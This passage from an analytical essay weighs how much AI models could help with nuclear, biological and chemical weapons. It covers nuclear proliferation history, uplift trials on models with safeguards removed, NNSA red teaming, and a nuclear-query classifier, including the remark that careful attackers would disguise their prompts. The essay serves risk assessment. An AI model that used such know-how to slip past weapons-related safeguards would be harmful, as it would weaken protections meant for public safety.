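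An AI could plausibly lower one of these barriers, the need for specialised expertise. It would be most useful to a government that already had engineers, money and uranium, and least useful to a private person with none of these. If it helped several more countries enrich uranium in secret, the result would be grave, but a bomb made from ordinary materials would still be impossible. The remedies proposed in the policy literature also target states and suppliers: tighter export controls on equipment, more reporting to the IAEA, and inspection methods designed for lasers instead of centrifuges. *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (Mintz and Sharp, 2026) presents a framework for meeting the demand for nuclear energy without giving more countries enrichment technology. These proposals all assume that whoever controls enrichment largely controls who can have a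 bomb, which would be false if a weapon could be made without fissile material.

### Red mercury

People have claimed to have such a weapon. In the late 1980s newspapers began to mention "red mercury", supposedly a secret Soviet material. Sellers said it could do different things depending on what the buyer wanted, from hiding aircraft from radar to setting off a nuclear explosion, and asked between $100,000 and $300,000 a kilogram. The samples police seized contained common mercury compounds, or plain mercury mixed with red dye.

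The red mercury story survived partly because secrecy around nuclear weapons makes any denial look suspicious. Samuel Cohen, an American physicist known as the father of the neutron bomb, maintained that red mercury was real, that the Soviet Union had used it in softball-sized bombs, and that American officials were hiding the truth because they had no way to control such a weapon. The same reasoning, with the same weakness, appears in Yudkowsky's novella, where physicists conceal a deadly constant. Nobody has independently confirmed Cohen's claim, and colleagues who knew the field well, including Edward Teller, rejected it.

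The red mercury hoax does provide evidence about demand. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, discussed a *New York Times Magazine* article on Islamic State's interest in red mercury, which had acquired "almost mythological status" among smugglers, arms traffickers and some terrorists. An undercover reporter known as the "fake sheikh" helped police in London arrest three men in 2004 on suspicion of trying to buy a kilogram. An IAEA spokesman said at the time that red mercury didn't exist and called it "malarkey". The prosecution argued that it made no difference whether the substance was real, but the court cleared all three men in 2006, as The Independent reported.

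Would-be nuclear terrorists have lost time and money to swindlers, and exposed themselves to police stings, because they couldn't tell real material from fake. A capable AI could have told them they were wasting their money, which would be a small and unusual kind of uplift.

### Bombs that use only fusion

A pure fusion weapon, which would ignite its fuel without a fission bomb, is a more credible idea. The fuel would be much easier to get than uranium-235, since deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, occurs in ordinary water. But it is hard to ignite. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse in large numbers only at temperatures of many millions of degrees. Existing hydrogen bombs reach those temperatures by setting off a fission bomb first, so they still need fissile material.

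The United States spent many millions of dollars between 1952 and 1992 trying to develop a pure fusion weapon. In 1998 the Department of Energy declassified a statement that "no credible design for a pure fusion weapon resulted from the DOE investment". The same year, the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research warned in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* that laboratory fusion research in the United States, France and Russia might lead to such weapons and create severe new proliferation dangers.

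Since then, as Heinrichs, Creedon and Remler note in their account of fusion and the American nuclear deterrent, researchers have got more energy out of a fusion target than the lasers delivered to it. Those lasers fill a building the size of a sports stadium and draw far more electricity than they deliver as light. People can therefore start fusion without a fission bomb, but at present the equipment is too large and expensive for a weapon, which has to be portable, or at least cheap enough to destroy. Wentworth's imaginary garage generator assumes that someone has solved this problem of size and cost, which decades of research have not done.

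### How sure can anyone be?

All of this rests on current physics, and the experts of 2026 could also be wrong, as physicists have been badly wrong before. Until the end of 1938, almost none of them expected that a uranium nucleus could split in two. The chemist Ida Noddack had suggested in 1934 that heavy nuclei might break into large pieces, but few took her seriously. By then, Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split it, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. In 1937, the leading experts would have said confidently, and wrongly, that no single bomb could destroy a city.

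One reason to doubt it is that physicists know far more now than when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence for fission, only six years after the neutron was discovered. Since then, rival countries have had decades and a strong military incentive to find a shortcut. The major open questions in physics mostly concern energies that only giant accelerators or exploding stars can reach, or forms of matter that barely affect ordinary matter, so answering them is unlikely to reveal a way to make a weapon from ordinary materials. Industry, lightning and meteorites have also heated, crushed and electrified such materials in countless ways without causing a nuclear explosion.

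The history of fission also supports the pessimist less than it first seems to. Fission was about as great a surprise as nuclear physics could produce, yet a weapon based on it still needed rare material and huge factories. A weapon made from ordinary materials would require another discovery that was both unforeseen and easy to exploit.

The remaining doubt is mostly about unknown combinations of known effects. The laws of nature can be well understood while most of the arrangements they allow remain untried, like the fatal spark on Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand. But the energy argument narrows the search considerably, because any unknown arrangement would still have to split heavy nuclei, fuse light ones, or release energy that someone had already stored in an exotic material such as antimatter, which takes vast equipment to make. The least implausible surprises are therefore a much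 easier way to start fusion and a much cheaper way to make fissile material. Physicists have worked hard on both, but nobody has proved that either is impossible.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) largely undermines the argument that AI isn't good enough at physics to find a way to make a nuclear weapon from ordinary materials, if one exists. It tested five AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of under $3. In several cases the researchers first marked its answer wrong, then found that the mistake was in the human solution. It still solved 46 without internet access, which suggests that it had memorised much of the literature. The two open-weight models solved only 27 and 21 problems with internet access.

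These were what Chandra and colleagues call "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher applies known techniques to a new case. None required a new theory, and the researchers say that AI systems working alone have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They find current systems poor at choosing interesting questions and at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. Someone looking for an unknown weapon would need those abilities too, and would then have to run experiments, because calculations about untested conditions may be wrong. But a lack of skill at known physics is no longer the obstacle, and AI systems may soon gain the abilities they now lack.

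Nobody knows how to estimate the chance that an easy recipe exists, even to within a factor of a thousand. Suppose the chance were one in 10,000, and releasing a model would lead to 1,000 attacks if the recipe existed. The expected number of attacks would then be 0.1. That would be a serious risk, but the one in 10,000 is invented, and the same reasoning could be used against physics degrees or any AI that is good at science. To justify withholding a particular model, a developer would need some sign that the model had brought such a recipe closer to being discovered.

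Better AI could reduce the uncertainty about whether an easy weapon is possible, but it could also help someone find one. If very capable systems searched for such a weapon and kept finding reasons why each idea failed, that would be stronger evidence against it than the fact that human physicists haven't reported one, since they have had less time and may have kept secrets. But the search might succeed, so whoever ran it would need to decide beforehand who could see the result.

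## How much of the difficulty of building a nuclear weapon is a lack of knowledge?

Knowledge matters least to someone with no fissile material and much more to a group that has stolen some, because it may then determine whether the group can cause a nuclear explosion. Physicists have tested the value of public knowledge by designing bombs on paper, and several governments have tested it in practice by trying to copy another country's weapon.

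### Designing a bomb from public sources

In early 1964 four countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials worried about the "Nth country", meaning whichever state came next. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's scientists and design a bomb with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, using only published literature. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

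The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified records, has published the surviving records of this Nth Country Experiment. The physicists could use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help. They didn't have to build anything or solve problems of engineering and manufacture. They still needed security clearances, because American law would treat any weapon design they produced as secret. The organisers expected the work to take a year, but the physicists, working part-time, took three.

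By April 1967 Dobson and Selden had a design they considered credible without a test. They had chosen the harder of the two kinds of bomb used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the design, remarked that a government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem.

The public can't tell how well the bomb would have worked, because officials have removed the technical conclusions from the records. In the surviving parts of the review, Eby and Germain wrote that the laboratory's calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures, and they thought confidence in the expected yield was unwarranted. But Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, had told the designers the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order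 of magnitude as Hiroshima.

The historian Alex Wellerstein thinks people should stop citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) offers a hunch that the bomb would have yielded a few kilotons at most. He also wrote that nothing in the final report implied that anyone but the designers expected it to work as planned. Records released since then weaken that point a little, because they show that Frank told officials at the time that the experiment had been a success, though he may only have meant that the design was plausible.

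The participants were also unusually able. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Unlike the scientists of the Manhattan Project, they also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of research published since 1945.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who called himself a below-average physics student, set out to show in a paper that almost any intelligent person could design a bomb. He wanted the government to guard plutonium better. He had read about Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer who argued that fissile material was the only real barrier to a crude weapon. The physicist Freeman Dyson supervised the paper but gave him no secret information, so Phillips relied on public documents, his own calculations and phone calls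 to companies. Dyson gave the paper an A and took it out of circulation.

In *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, Lange recalls that people at Princeton argued for months over whether the bomb designed by Phillips, a twenty-year-old, would work. Dyson thought the sketch was too rough for the question to mean anything, but he was frightened by how quickly Phillips had collected the information. In early 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy tried to buy the design, and Phillips went to the FBI.

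These exercises show that the basic principles of a bomb were no longer secret half a century ago, but not that the designers could have made one. None of them had to produce plutonium, shape it, assemble a device or survive the work, and none found out which of their assumptions were wrong. Wellerstein thinks the hardest part of designing a weapon today is having any confidence that it will work as expected. American and Soviet designers got that confidence from a long series of test explosions.

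A terrorist would need less confidence in a bomb's performance than a general would. Taylor argued in the 1970s that even a yield below one kiloton, less than a tenth of Hiroshima's, would be devastating in the right place. The Nth Country physicists were aiming for a much bigger yield, so their experiment provides little evidence about how hard it would be to make a bomb good enough for terrorism.

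### What the experts concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment (1977) advised the United States Congress, in *The Non-State Adversary* and other chapters of the same report, on who could build a bomb if they already had the material. It concluded that a small group with no access to secret documents could possibly make a crude one. The group would need at least a versatile technician and someone who could understand the technical literature in several fields. It probably couldn't predict the yield accurately, the bomb might fail completely, and a careless member might die making it. A government that wanted a reliable weapon would need more than a dozen experienced specialists, about two years and a few tens of millions of dollars, not counting the material.

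The office was less sure that any group would want to do it. It had no evidence that one had ever tried to get material for a bomb, and no single terrorist incident in the previous 50 years had killed more than 150 people. It noted that terrorists could already have killed more people than they did, and that mass murder might drive away their supporters. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, have since made that record a poor guide, though the technical conclusion has held up better.

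Ten years later, Taylor considered the same question with four others who had long experience of nuclear weapons work, including Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos. In *Can Terrorists Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Mark, Taylor and colleagues (1987) concluded that newcomers could build a crude device if they met a number of requirements. But the group would have to include specialists, because raiding a plant takes different skills from using the material inside it. A small, sophisticated weapon was beyond what they called a "fly-by-night terrorist group", though a hostile government might train a team to make one. They also wrote that even the established laboratories sometimes found flaws in their own work.

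Later assessments are similar. Medalia (2005), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, told Congress that a terrorist nuclear attack would be difficult but plausible. Bunn and Wier, in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction*, say building a nuclear weapon might be one of the hardest missions a terrorist group could attempt, but they see little reason to be confident that a highly capable group with enough material would fail. These assessments agree, but they are untested because, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had enough fissile material to try.

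### Skills that nobody wrote down

These experts may make the work sound too easy. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that much of what a weapons programme needs is tacit knowledge. This knowledge hasn't been written down, and perhaps can't be, so people acquire it through practice or from someone who already has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish it from explicit knowledge, which can be put into words or symbols and copied in documents or computer files (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

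They conclude that if designers stopped work and trained nobody to replace them, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented, even with every blueprint still in the archive. A 1995 article in The Independent summarized the argument as saying that rebuilding the weapons would be possible, but much harder than people commonly think.

The historian Michael Aaron Dennis applied the idea to the spread of nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in a CIA journal. His first example is the cyclotron, an early machine for smashing atoms. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often couldn't build one until they hired somebody who had worked there. Weapons design takes even longer to learn. An American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer,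 and at the height of the Cold War the country had only about 50 people at that level.

When Livermore opened in 1952, its staff had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test bombs fizzled. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower holding the device. The designers were trying new materials and techniques, which made the task harder, so the failures don't show that they couldn't have copied an existing bomb.

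The Soviet Union copied the American bomb with the help of detailed documents from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, but it still needed four years, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Dennis attributes this to having to reinvent the Americans' unwritten skills. That surely explains some of the time, but the Soviet Union also had to build an entire nuclear industry, which would have taken years even with the best instruction.

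The first Soviet, British, French and Chinese tests all worked, which counts against the strongest form of the tacit-knowledge argument. North Korea's first, in 2006, produced less than a kiloton. Given enough money and material, scientists who had never made a nuclear weapon repeatedly learned how. Dennis accepts this. He thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme, but will cause more early failures, raise the cost and delay the result.

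That is compatible with what Mark and Taylor wrote, because they asked whether a group could make one crude device, while MacKenzie and Spinardi studied programmes that wanted dependable weapons. The two pairs disagree about how often a first attempt would fail. Unlike a state, which can survive several failures, a group with only enough stolen material for one bomb could not try again.

### Governments with somebody else's design

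Pakistan and Libya both had help they could not have found in a library. According to news reports that Dennis cites with caution, China gave Pakistan a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. Dennis thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb, because its scientists still had to learn how to make what was in the design.

Pakistan's effort to enrich its own uranium began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He brought centrifuge designs back to Pakistan, and he knew which companies supplied the parts. Khan later ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Most of what it sold was for producing fissile material, which suggests its customers thought they lacked the means to make it.

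Libya was Khan's most ambitious customer and the least successful. Khan apparently promised it a complete, ready-to-run system. When Libya gave up the programme in December 2003, it had produced no enriched uranium and much of its centrifuge equipment was still in crates. It had also received documents on weapon design, but Libyan officials told the IAEA that they had nobody competent to evaluate them. The programme had oil money, government protection and years to work, but it was short of engineers who could turn equipment and drawings into a working plant.

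Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was rich, had recruited science graduates, and had thousands of followers in Russia. A senior member's notebook contained a question about the price of a nuclear warhead. In 1993 the cult bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where it hoped to find uranium. But it would still have had to enrich any uranium it mined, and it never got a warhead or any fissile material. It turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

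Better knowledge wouldn't have given Aum a nuclear weapon, but it might have persuaded the cult to abandon uranium sooner and spend the money on chemical weapons. Good advice therefore isn't necessarily harmless just because it leads someone away from nuclear weapons.

### Could an AI teach the unwritten part?

An AI that answers follow-up questions can correct a reader's misunderstandings, which a library can't do, so the history of paper designs is an incomplete guide to how much an AI would help. *Types of Knowledge and Their Roles in Technology Transfer* divides knowledge into information, skills, judgement and wisdom. An AI can plainly supply information, but it is less clear whether it can supply judgement, meaning here the ability to tell a serious problem from a trivial one, or skills, which include manual ones.

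The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because an expert's "raised eyebrows" might reveal that an idea was good or bad. If a facial expression could have spoiled the experiment, then an AI with expert judgement would be a great advantage, since it could criticise each draft for as long as the user liked. The thought experiment assumes an AI of this kind.

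If only a few dozen people have that judgement, and much of it came from secret tests, a real AI trained on public text won't simply have absorbed it. It could work some of it out from physics, as a very good physicist might, but neither the AI nor its user could easily check the answer. Weapons laboratories corrected their computer predictions against real explosions. Dennis reports that MacKenzie and Spinardi's research suggests between 10 and 30 per cent of American tests served mainly to check the programs. Without such data, an AI might trust its predictions too much, as the Nth Country physicists did.

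Manual skill is harder still to pass on in conversation, though not impossible. Plenty of knowledge is unwritten only because nobody bothered to write it down, or because the right advice depends on what has just gone wrong. An AI that can look at a photograph and suggest what to try next could replace some of the help a beginner would otherwise get from a colleague. The user would still have to practise, and practising with rare and dangerous material is expensive.

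Tacit knowledge also becomes less important as people build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method for copying DNA. In its early years, each laboratory relied on the one technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Nobody sells an equivalent for nuclear weapons, and governments watch the market for specialised equipment. Still, today's unwritten skills may not be a permanent barrier, especially if AI systems become able to run machines as well as advise people.

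The Nth Country Experiment tested one part of the job, applying known physics on paper, and the best AI systems already do that part well. The three years that three part-time physicists took in the 1960s are therefore a poor guide to how long design would take in future.

### Is the knowledge worth guarding?

Karl Muth, who teaches at the University of Chicago, thinks governments should stop trying to keep basic bomb designs secret. In *Open-Source Nukes* (2025), he argues that the world's real protection is the scarcity of fissile material and how carefully governments guard it. He says that knowledge spreads every year, but uranium isn't getting more common or much easier to enrich. He compares the secrecy to hiding the design of the microwave oven, which is slightly newer than the nuclear reactor.

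Muth goes further and proposes a public archive of older, tested designs for relatively low-yield weapons, with strict controls on nuclear material still in place. He wants to protect people who live near secret laboratories and test sites, since a state that could copy a safe design would have less reason to experiment. He compares this to Volvo letting every carmaker use its three-point seat belt for free, which spared its rivals from inventing worse ones.

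Muth is right that obtaining fissile material is a bigger barrier than design knowledge. In the Nth Country Experiment's cost estimates, producing the plutonium was the major expense. The National Security Archive's editors agree that access to fissile material is the most significant barrier. Yet although they often argue for more disclosure, they find it hard to fault the judgement that design information deserves special protection.

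The best reply to Muth is that lack of knowledge, though the smaller barrier, matters when a group gets past the bigger one and obtains the material. Suppose a group has one chance in 1,000 of stealing enough material and, if it succeeds, one chance in ten of making it explode. Its overall chance is one in 10,000. If published designs or an AI raised the second figure to one in two, the overall chance would be one in 2,000, five times as high, even with the material guarded just as well. These numbers are invented, but whatever the real ones are, multiplying the second chance multiplies the overall chance by the same factor.

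A tested design would also give a builder much more reason than Dobson, Selden and Phillips had to believe the weapon would work. That makes Muth's archive more dangerous than the scattered information that is already public. Its benefits are also doubtful. Muth notes that a country with little test data will struggle to predict yields, so any serious programme will probably involve extensive testing. If that is still true of a country that has the archive's drawings, many of the experiments he wants to prevent would happen anyway.

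### Individuals, groups and states

For a lone individual, lack of knowledge is a small part of the difficulty. Even with a perfect tutor, such a person would still be working alone and without fissile material. Muth mentions a teenager who tried to build a reactor in his mother's garden shed for a scout badge, and another who built a small fusion device at 14. Both cases show how far nuclear knowledge has spread, but neither teenager came close to building a weapon.

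Knowledge matters most to a group that already has stolen nuclear material, so an AI could help such a group most. Al-Qaeda's behaviour suggests that it saw expertise as a bottleneck. Monblatt (2007), in *Nuclear Terrorism*, reports that in August 2001 Osama bin Laden asked two former Pakistani nuclear officials to help him find other scientists who could build a bomb. Recruiting specialists is slow, and every approach risks reaching someone who will inform the police. An AI that could replace even some of them would make the group more competent, smaller and harder to detect. It wouldn't make success likely, since the group would still have to do unfamiliar work with no material to waste. But the experts' assessments give little reason to count on the group failing, and this is the best argument for keeping detailed weapons help out of a model that anyone can download.

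States can usually find physicists, and many could train any others they need. For them, knowledge mostly affects how long a programme takes and how many mistakes it makes, while the enrichment plant or reactor determines whether it produces a bomb at all. An AI might help more with running the plant or reactor than with designing the weapon, and countries like Libya might have gained the most. Dennis points out that slow learning gives other governments time to notice a secret programme and respond. A state that learned faster would give them less time.

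## How much do present AI models help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons?

Published tests suggest that the best AI models of 2026 can give real help to someone trying to make a known biological weapon, though probably not enough for a beginner to succeed. There is less evidence about chemical weapons. Almost no test results on nuclear weapons are public, because the people best qualified to run the tests work for a government that keeps the results secret.

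### How researchers measure uplift

Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, a note for the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, promises four questions to ask about a model and then lists five:

- Can the model produce anything relevant to making such a weapon?
- Does it add something new, or only repackage what is already online?
- Would it be reasonable and proportionate to stop it from giving that answer?
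- Does the law, for example on exports, already forbid the answer?
- Is it practical to control the answer when people can download other models?

It is much harder to show that a model's answers add anything than to show that they are relevant. Stewart thought that how much a model adds depends partly on whether it can pass on tacit knowledge.

The cheapest tests are sets of questions. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has multiple-choice questions with images. Human experts get about 22 per cent of them right. Claude Mythos 5.1 gets 58 per cent, according to the *System Card* (September 2026) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also beats the experts, with 40 per cent, yet Anthropic considers this older model too weak to need its stronger protections. If Anthropic is right about that, beating experts at such questions isn't enough to make a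 model dangerous.

In expert red teaming, specialists act as attackers. They question a model at length, follow up on its answers and rate how much it helped. This is closer to real use than a quiz, but it relies on the judgement of a few people, who may help the model get past mistakes that a beginner would miss.

A controlled trial measures uplift most directly, because it compares people who have the model with people who don't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes one in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent. People with Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model whose safeguards Anthropic had removed for the trial, scored 63 per cent, and people with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 per cent.

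Anthropic had set an uplift of 2.8 times as the threshold for stronger safeguards. That corresponds to a score of 70 per cent, which is within the trial's 13-point margin of error, so the result could not show whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards anyway. But every participant's plan had critical failures, which suggests that none would have worked as written.

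A later trial, in which participants wrote virology protocols, also counted critical failures. *Section 2*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's results, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Participants did worse with the newer Opus model than with the older one, so differences of about one failure may be due to chance.

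Averages like these could hide an important change. Suppose a single critical failure ruins a plan and failures occur independently. An average of 6.6 failures per plan would then leave about one plan in 700 with none, and an average of 4.3 would leave about one in 70. Real failures aren't independent, since people using the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But a model's users could still become ten times as likely to succeed while failing nearly every time, and a trial with a few dozen participants would probably miss the improvement.

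Anthropic runs many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model knows. The results indicate what someone could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, so they are especially relevant to a model that people could download and alter.

Tests with volunteers measure planning and knowledge, because no responsible company would ask people to make a real weapon. Anthropic gives this as one reason it is unsure how much its models would help an attacker over a project lasting months. It also doesn't know how skilled real attackers would be, and the experts it relies on disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters.

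### Nuclear tests with secret results

A private company can't properly test what a model knows about nuclear weapons, because many of the right answers are secret. Anthropic therefore turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that looks after American nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading AI model in a top secret environment. The NNSA then tested later Claude models on top secret servers, according to Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) in WIRED.

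Anthropic has described this testing in general terms, along with a filter that resulted from it. Its account leaves out the questions, the models' answers and the NNSA's judgement of how useful those answers would have been, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude ever gave serious help with a nuclear weapon, or whether later models gave more than earlier ones. They also can't compare Claude with models that anyone can download, the comparison that someone deciding whether to release a new model would most want.

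There is a good reason for the secrecy. If the NNSA confirmed that a model had worked out something classified, it would reveal that this was possible and roughly where to look. But the secrecy leaves the public relying on a company that sells the model and an agency that can't explain its conclusions.

Outsiders can still estimate how much a model might help by looking at the work involved in building a weapon. Stewart lists the stages of a nuclear weapons programme, which include mining and enriching uranium, running reactors, reprocessing their fuel, and designing and manufacturing the weapon. Each requires its own expertise. He considers five ways a model might help: outlining a process, solving problems that arise, writing code for simulations, designing parts, and sending those designs to a manufacturer. He thinks an outline would add little because books already contain that information,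 and he expects simulation code to be among the most useful kinds of help.

In early 2024 Stewart was somewhat reassured that models couldn't produce working engineering designs, and he thought it would be foolhardy to rely on one for anything critical. He also warned that these limits might disappear quickly, and some have. Tests by Chandra and colleagues showed that the best systems can now do expert-level physics calculations, and these systems have also become far better at writing software. A model that writes and corrects simulation code could plausibly save a state's engineers a good deal of time. The remaining reassurance comes mostly from the scarcity of fissile material, which doesn't depend on how good the models are.

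### A filter for nuclear questions

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and the NNSA had built a classifier, a separate AI system that sorts nuclear-related conversations into harmless and concerning ones. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs, written so that it could be shared outside government. To protect users' privacy, Anthropic tested the classifier on invented prompts instead of real conversations, more than 300 of them according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

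If the classifier missed 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts and made no other errors, its overall error rate of 3.8 per cent means that about 73 per cent of the test prompts were harmful. A test of 300 prompts would then have contained only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags almost 4 per cent of harmless conversations could, with some luck, flag none of those 80.

False alarms matter a great deal in real use, because almost everyone who mentions nuclear weapons to a chatbot is a student, a worried newspaper reader or someone else with no plan to build one. If one nuclear conversation in 10,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others, there would be about 100 false alarms for each dangerous conversation.

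Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on part of its real traffic. Some conversations about events in the Middle East were flagged, but a second system that summarises several flagged conversations together identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged members of Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, and a careful attacker would try to sound like an engineering student.

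Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a bomb as a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them, and a filter to stop it achieves nothing. Gault's article also notes that the original science is 80 years old and that North Korea built nuclear weapons without a chatbot's help.

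Khlaaf is right that a successful filter doesn't show there was anything dangerous to stop. But a model can provide information that wasn't in its training data if it can combine public facts and do the calculations that connect them, as the Nth Country physicists did. The NNSA may know how far Claude could get this way, but the public doesn't. The North Korean example involves a state with its own scientists and reactors, so it is weak evidence about a small group that has stolen plutonium and can't find a physicist.

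Anthropic offered to share its method with other developers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Any company that hosts its own model could run a similar classifier.

### The break with the government

In February 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department threatened the partnership. Anthropic had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported that on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave some departments six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

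The order affected the nuclear laboratories directly. Claude was available throughout the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). In early March the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of Anthropic's technology, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (2026). Read literally, the order also covers safety testing, since NNSA staff can't test a model without running it.

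Anthropic has fought the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label in court, with mixed results. A judge in California ruled in August that the label was unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), and Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case.

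None of these rulings is about the nuclear tests, and it isn't publicly clear whether the NNSA still runs them. If it has stopped, it did so just as the models became much more capable. In that case, Anthropic's classifier would be based on warning signs that the NNSA chose after testing older models, and nobody would be allowed to tell Anthropic what those signs now miss.

### Why Anthropic's thresholds leave out nuclear weapons

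Anthropic used to group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together. Its 2026 capability thresholds, the levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, refer only to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's stated reason, in a footnote to the February Risk Report, is that knowledge can speed up the development of these weapons much more than that of radiological and nuclear weapons, threats which are "more bottlenecked by access to materials".

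That fits what is known about fissile material and is a sensible way to divide limited attention. It is less convincing as a reason not to test models for nuclear risks at all, since a model could still help a group that had stolen the material. Anthropic seems to have accepted this, because it wrote in the same footnote that it was still working closely with the Department of Energy on nuclear risks. The president's order came in the same month.

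Anthropic also ranks chemical weapons below biological ones. Attackers would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to kill a catastrophic number of people, which would give the authorities chances to stop them partway. A disease could spread by itself after a single release, so Anthropic gives priority to agents that could cause a pandemic.

### The biological and chemical results

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a known weapon and use it. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

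The September system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is for the general public, while Mythos has looser restrictions and is available only to people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic treats the model as having passed the lower threshold, though it says it can't be fully confident of this. It judges that the model has not passed the higher one.

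Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, which test whether a model can plan a complex process from beginning to end. Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. The earlier Mythos Preview had already scored 0.81 and 0.94, so these tasks no longer show much about whether newer models are more dangerous.

The experts' ratings are more informative. The experts used a scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few specialists could provide). The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, which means that it saves an expert significant time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. Those who had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, rated the new one as equal or worse. Of the three chemists, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it 0. These ratings are too few and too different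 to support a conclusion about chemistry.

The experts also rated the attack scenarios they had developed with the model as largely feasible, but they had guided the model themselves. Anthropic science fellows who tried to design a new or enhanced agent produced plans that graders found only marginally feasible. The fellows said that the model rejected weak ideas and helped them choose between options, but that they needed their own expertise to ask questions in a way that got useful answers.

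A separate exercise tested the same abilities on a defensive problem. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but this is only their opinion, since no team had to work without it. Although there were only five teams, the result suggests that a model can make up for much of the gap between a trained biologist and a specialist in a particular field, but not that it can make up for a lack of training in biology, which the exercise didn't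 test.

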